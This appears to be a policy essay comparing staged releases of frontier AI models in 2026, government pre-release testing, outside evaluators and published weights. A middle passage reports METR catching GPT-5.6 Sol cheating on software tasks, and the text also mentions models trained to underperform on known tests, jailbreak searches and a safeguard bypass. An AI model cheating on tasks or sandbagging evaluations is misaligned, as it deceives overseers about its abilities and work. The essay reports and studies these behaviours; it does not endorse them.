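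OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Outside experts also attacked the model and were to continue during the preview. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they hindered legitimate work.

Like the first users of Mythos, the 20 partners had little reason to misuse the model, so they could provide almost no evidence on whether the safeguards stop misuse. They are better at showing whether the safeguards block legitimate work, but if 1 in 100 organisations would have serious trouble with the safeguards, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 partners would.

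The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, examined GPT-5.6 during the preview. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July.

Axios' *Scoop* described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 days earlier. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it may not have felt free to refuse a voluntary request.

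According to the Center for AI Safety, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that it had caught the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, and the finding did not prevent general release. No threshold had been set beforehand, so there is no way to judge whether the finding should have prevented it.

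### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to some cybersecurity defenders. It planned to add partners from its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced Fairwind in September as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners.

The rules for joining Fairwind are more explicit than those for the GPT-5.6 preview. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that organisations apply with a form and go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the tools, with secure logins and records of use, and they may not share access. The programme has more than 650 partners, including national cyber agencies, hospitals, banks and energy companies.

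According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google reported that Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on a test of determining whether flaws can be exploited. Carbon ran these tests without its safeguards, so the scores indicate how dangerous it could be if someone got past them, but not how hard that would be. Google also reported that no attack succeeded on the security company Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions.

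Clubic's *Deux semaines après Gemini 4 Argon, Google frappe déjà un nouveau coup* adds that Google submitted Carbon to the US government's voluntary evaluation. Google said it would gather feedback and refine the safeguards before opening the model to others, but it gave no date or pass mark.

On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Consumers needed Google's AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). This second stage excluded people who couldn't or wouldn't pay, but not a well-funded attacker.

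Carbon's limited stage lasted 13 days, as did the GPT-5.6 preview. Carbon's predecessor, Argon, also went from first launch to wider access in 13 days, from 30 September to 13 October, according to the dates in Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. If test results had determined how long these stages lasted, the lengths would probably have varied. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The companies may have set a schedule in advance and kept to it because no test result was bad enough to interrupt it.

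### Five releases compared

| Release | First cap | Who chose the users | Who tested | What was published | What opened the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | Anthropic, from a waiting list | Anthropic | attack success rates | better safeguards, with no set pass mark |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 50 organisations, for defence | Anthropic | Anthropic | a report on the model's abilities and safety | security requirements for new partners |
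| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | none for Fable 5; selected partners for Mythos 5; then zero for both | Anthropic, then the US government | Anthropic, two governments and private groups | Anthropic's account of the tests | a new safeguard and the end of the government's restrictions |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | about 20 partners | OpenAI, with the government | OpenAI, CAISI, METR and others | findings from OpenAI and METR | government tests and meetings, though officially OpenAI's own decision |
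| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | selected cyber defenders | Google | Google and the US government | Google's test scores | feedback and adjusted safeguards, with no set pass mark |

These releases differ from a scheme that admits a fixed share of users and runs a public test before each expansion. Except for the browser agent, the caps applied to organisations, and one partner with 200,000 employees might use a model more than thousands of ordinary customers combined.

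The companies also chose users who were unlikely to cause harm, whereas a random 1% of customers would include about 1% of the criminals.

Use also grew very steeply from one stage to the next. If each of OpenAI's 20 partners had 1,000 people using GPT-5.6 every day, they would have provided 260,000 person-days of use in 13 days. A service with 100 million daily users accumulates that much use in less than four minutes. If the prior probability that a system has no dangerous fault is 0.92, Bishop and colleagues' method would justify 95% confidence for about the first 19 minutes of general use.

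The general public had no part in most decisions to expand access. Fable 5 went through a public bounty before release, but Anthropic had not said which findings would stop the launch. The GPT-5.6 preview came closest to making expansion depend on an independent test, because a federal body tested the model before the next stage. But officials denied that the test was a condition for expansion, and Axios reported that the test had taken place without giving its results.

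### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks officials to design a voluntary process for the most capable models:

1. Officials develop a classified test of a model's skill in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
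2. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the limited preview. The order sets no minimum length for the preview itself and specifies no result that would end it. The classified threshold determines only which models the process covers, so a dangerous model that exceeds it can still be released to the public. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

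The length of the government's access was a compromise. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned that the measure would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

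The order gave officials 60 days to design the process, and they finished at about the deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but would not say what was in it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

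There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train a model to underperform on known questions and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules about who decides, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. If those rules are secret too, customers and competitors can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

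By May 2026, CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, had also left as CAISI's director after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. CAISI is independent of the developers by the definition used here, but it may find it hard to publish a result that displeases the White House.

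### Was the government right to intervene?

Officials had a serious reason to restrict GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that its abilities were "Mythos-like" and that the administration wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Two months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of that kind too dangerous to release to the public. Companies have an incentive to judge their own safeguards favourably, and a 13-day delay is minor compared with the damage a large cyberattack could do.

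OpenAI accepted the preview as a temporary measure but said such access control should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and international partners, and from many of the cyber defenders it is supposed to help. This is a good objection to long previews and to a process without published rules, but it is weaker against a short preview, since most defenders can manage with the previous model for two weeks.

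The case for the action against Fable 5 was much weaker. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the only attack code in the Amazon researchers' report. The company argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release anything.

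Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the government's own testers did not think the original safeguards were inadequate.

The government could reply that it didn't know this on 12 June. An official who hears that someone has broken the safeguards of a model with hundreds of millions of users may reasonably want to suspend it first and investigate afterwards. That would justify a suspension of a few days while experts repeated the test on older models, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. The restriction to foreigners also didn't fit the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Officials probably chose it because export controls were the legal power they had.

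Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process. The companies and the officials therefore disagreed more about the evidence and the procedure than about whether anyone should be able to delay a release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Tests just before a launch come late, when a company has announced its plans and customers are waiting. On 22 September, OpenAI said it would also let outside groups assess its models during training. These groups could then find a problem while OpenAI can still change how it trains the model, and before its staff rely on it.

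*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) compares OpenAI's September announcement with what Altman had promised ten days earlier. Altman had said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. In the announcement, OpenAI named no evaluator, set no terms of access, and said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had done before. The company was in talks with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

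The right to publish is the most important of these terms. An evaluator with full access who needs the company's permission to publish can improve the model but cannot warn the public if the company ignores a finding. OpenAI also did not say that an unfavourable assessment would delay a release, so the plan gives outsiders information but no control over when access widens.

Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a week earlier and named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, as the largest corporate user of its programming agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or governments, but said neither source exists yet.

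A shared fund would be fairly simple to set up. If five developers each paid in $40 million a year, it would match Anthropic's annual payment to Accenture, and no evaluator would depend on a single developer. The fund's managers would still have to be independent of the five.

### Who gets the head start?

Organisations with early access to a powerful model may gain an advantage over their competitors. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies. A small rival without access would find fewer flaws for its customers during the months of early access, and might lose some of those customers. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the best scores Anthropic had seen on many programming tasks, so it could be useful for much more than security.

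Government involvement in choosing the partners creates another danger. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from using its technology.

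Supporters of restricted access reply that defenders need a head start. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can search for flaws immediately, while defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and get it to every user. An attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet patched. Willison (2026) found this argument persuasive in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although he had been very critical of the browser pilot.

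A head start helps defenders only if they can repair flaws fast enough. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If maintainers could fix 1,000 a month, clearing the list would take about ten months, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Adding partners would lengthen the list without speeding up repairs, unless they also supplied programmers to fix the flaws.

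The argument also supports choosing partners by how many people depend on their software. When the maintainers of a widely used operating system repair a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even if no hospital had access to the model. But those repairs don't protect a local water company that runs its own unusual software. The executive order directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

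Clear rules can make early access fairer without giving up the head start. Fairwind accepts applications, and in October Anthropic opened three tiers of access that any security team can apply for. Companies could also publish the reasons for each refusal and limit early access to defensive work, so that partners cannot use it to build ordinary products sooner.

### Published weights

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled or had contracts for. A developer cannot recall published weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without contacting the developer. If 100,000 people download the weights and 99.9% of them delete their copies on request, 100 copies remain, and each can be copied again.

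Many of the safeguards disappear as well. Someone with the weights of Fable 5 could run it without its classifiers, which would in effect give them Mythos 5. The developer would also lose its records of use, and with them the chance to notice an attack or close an account.

A clean record during a hosted stage is poor evidence that publishing the weights would be safe. In Bishop and colleagues' formula, confidence falls towards P as the next stage gets longer. Published weights can be used indefinitely, so in the worst case the clean record adds nothing to what was known before deployment. The record also comes from use with safeguards in place, which some later users will remove.

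Published weights have an advantage in the dispute over privileged access because no company or official chooses who may use them, so a small security firm gets the model on the same day as a large one. But attackers also get it that day, so the defenders' head start has to come before publication.

Capping access to a hosted model also protects hardly anyone once another developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. One of the models that matched Fable 5's output in the disputed report was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models known for published weights. The government could restrict access to Fable 5, but not to copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

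### Commercial pressure on a voluntary gate

Voluntary testing before release depends on companies being willing to lose sales while they wait. Suppose a company could release a model now or wait two weeks for an outside test. Releasing now carries a 5% chance of a flaw that would cost the company $1 billion, so the test would save it an expected $50 million. Waiting would cost $20 million in sales if the company's main rival also waits, but $200 million if the rival releases immediately and takes its customers.

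The company should then wait if its rival waits and release if its rival releases. Both would be better off waiting, but the gate fails if either suspects that the other is about to launch. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem, which may be one reason Anthropic asks for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the strongest models.

Such a rule would not bind foreign developers. Axios described American companies as racing both one another and increasingly capable Chinese models with published weights. If waiting costs American companies $200 million because of a foreign competitor, a domestic rule will make them wait without reducing that loss, so they will lobby for shorter reviews. The companies that asked for 14 days instead of 90 were already lobbying before the order took effect.

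Google announced Carbon 15 days after opening Argon to the public. If each model needed the full 30 days of government access and then a 13-day preview, and Google waited for one to finish before starting the next, it could release no more than about eight a year. That limit would give a company good reason to skip the review for a model it considers only slightly better than the last, even though several small improvements can together make a model dangerous.

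Commercial pressure can also favor caution. Banks and hospitals may refuse to buy a model that has not passed an independent test, and a company that has been through a suspension knows how much an unsafe launch can hurt it. These incentives are strongest for failures that customers can see. A bank will notice if an agent deletes its emails, but it has much less reason to care if a criminal uses the same model to attack someone else.
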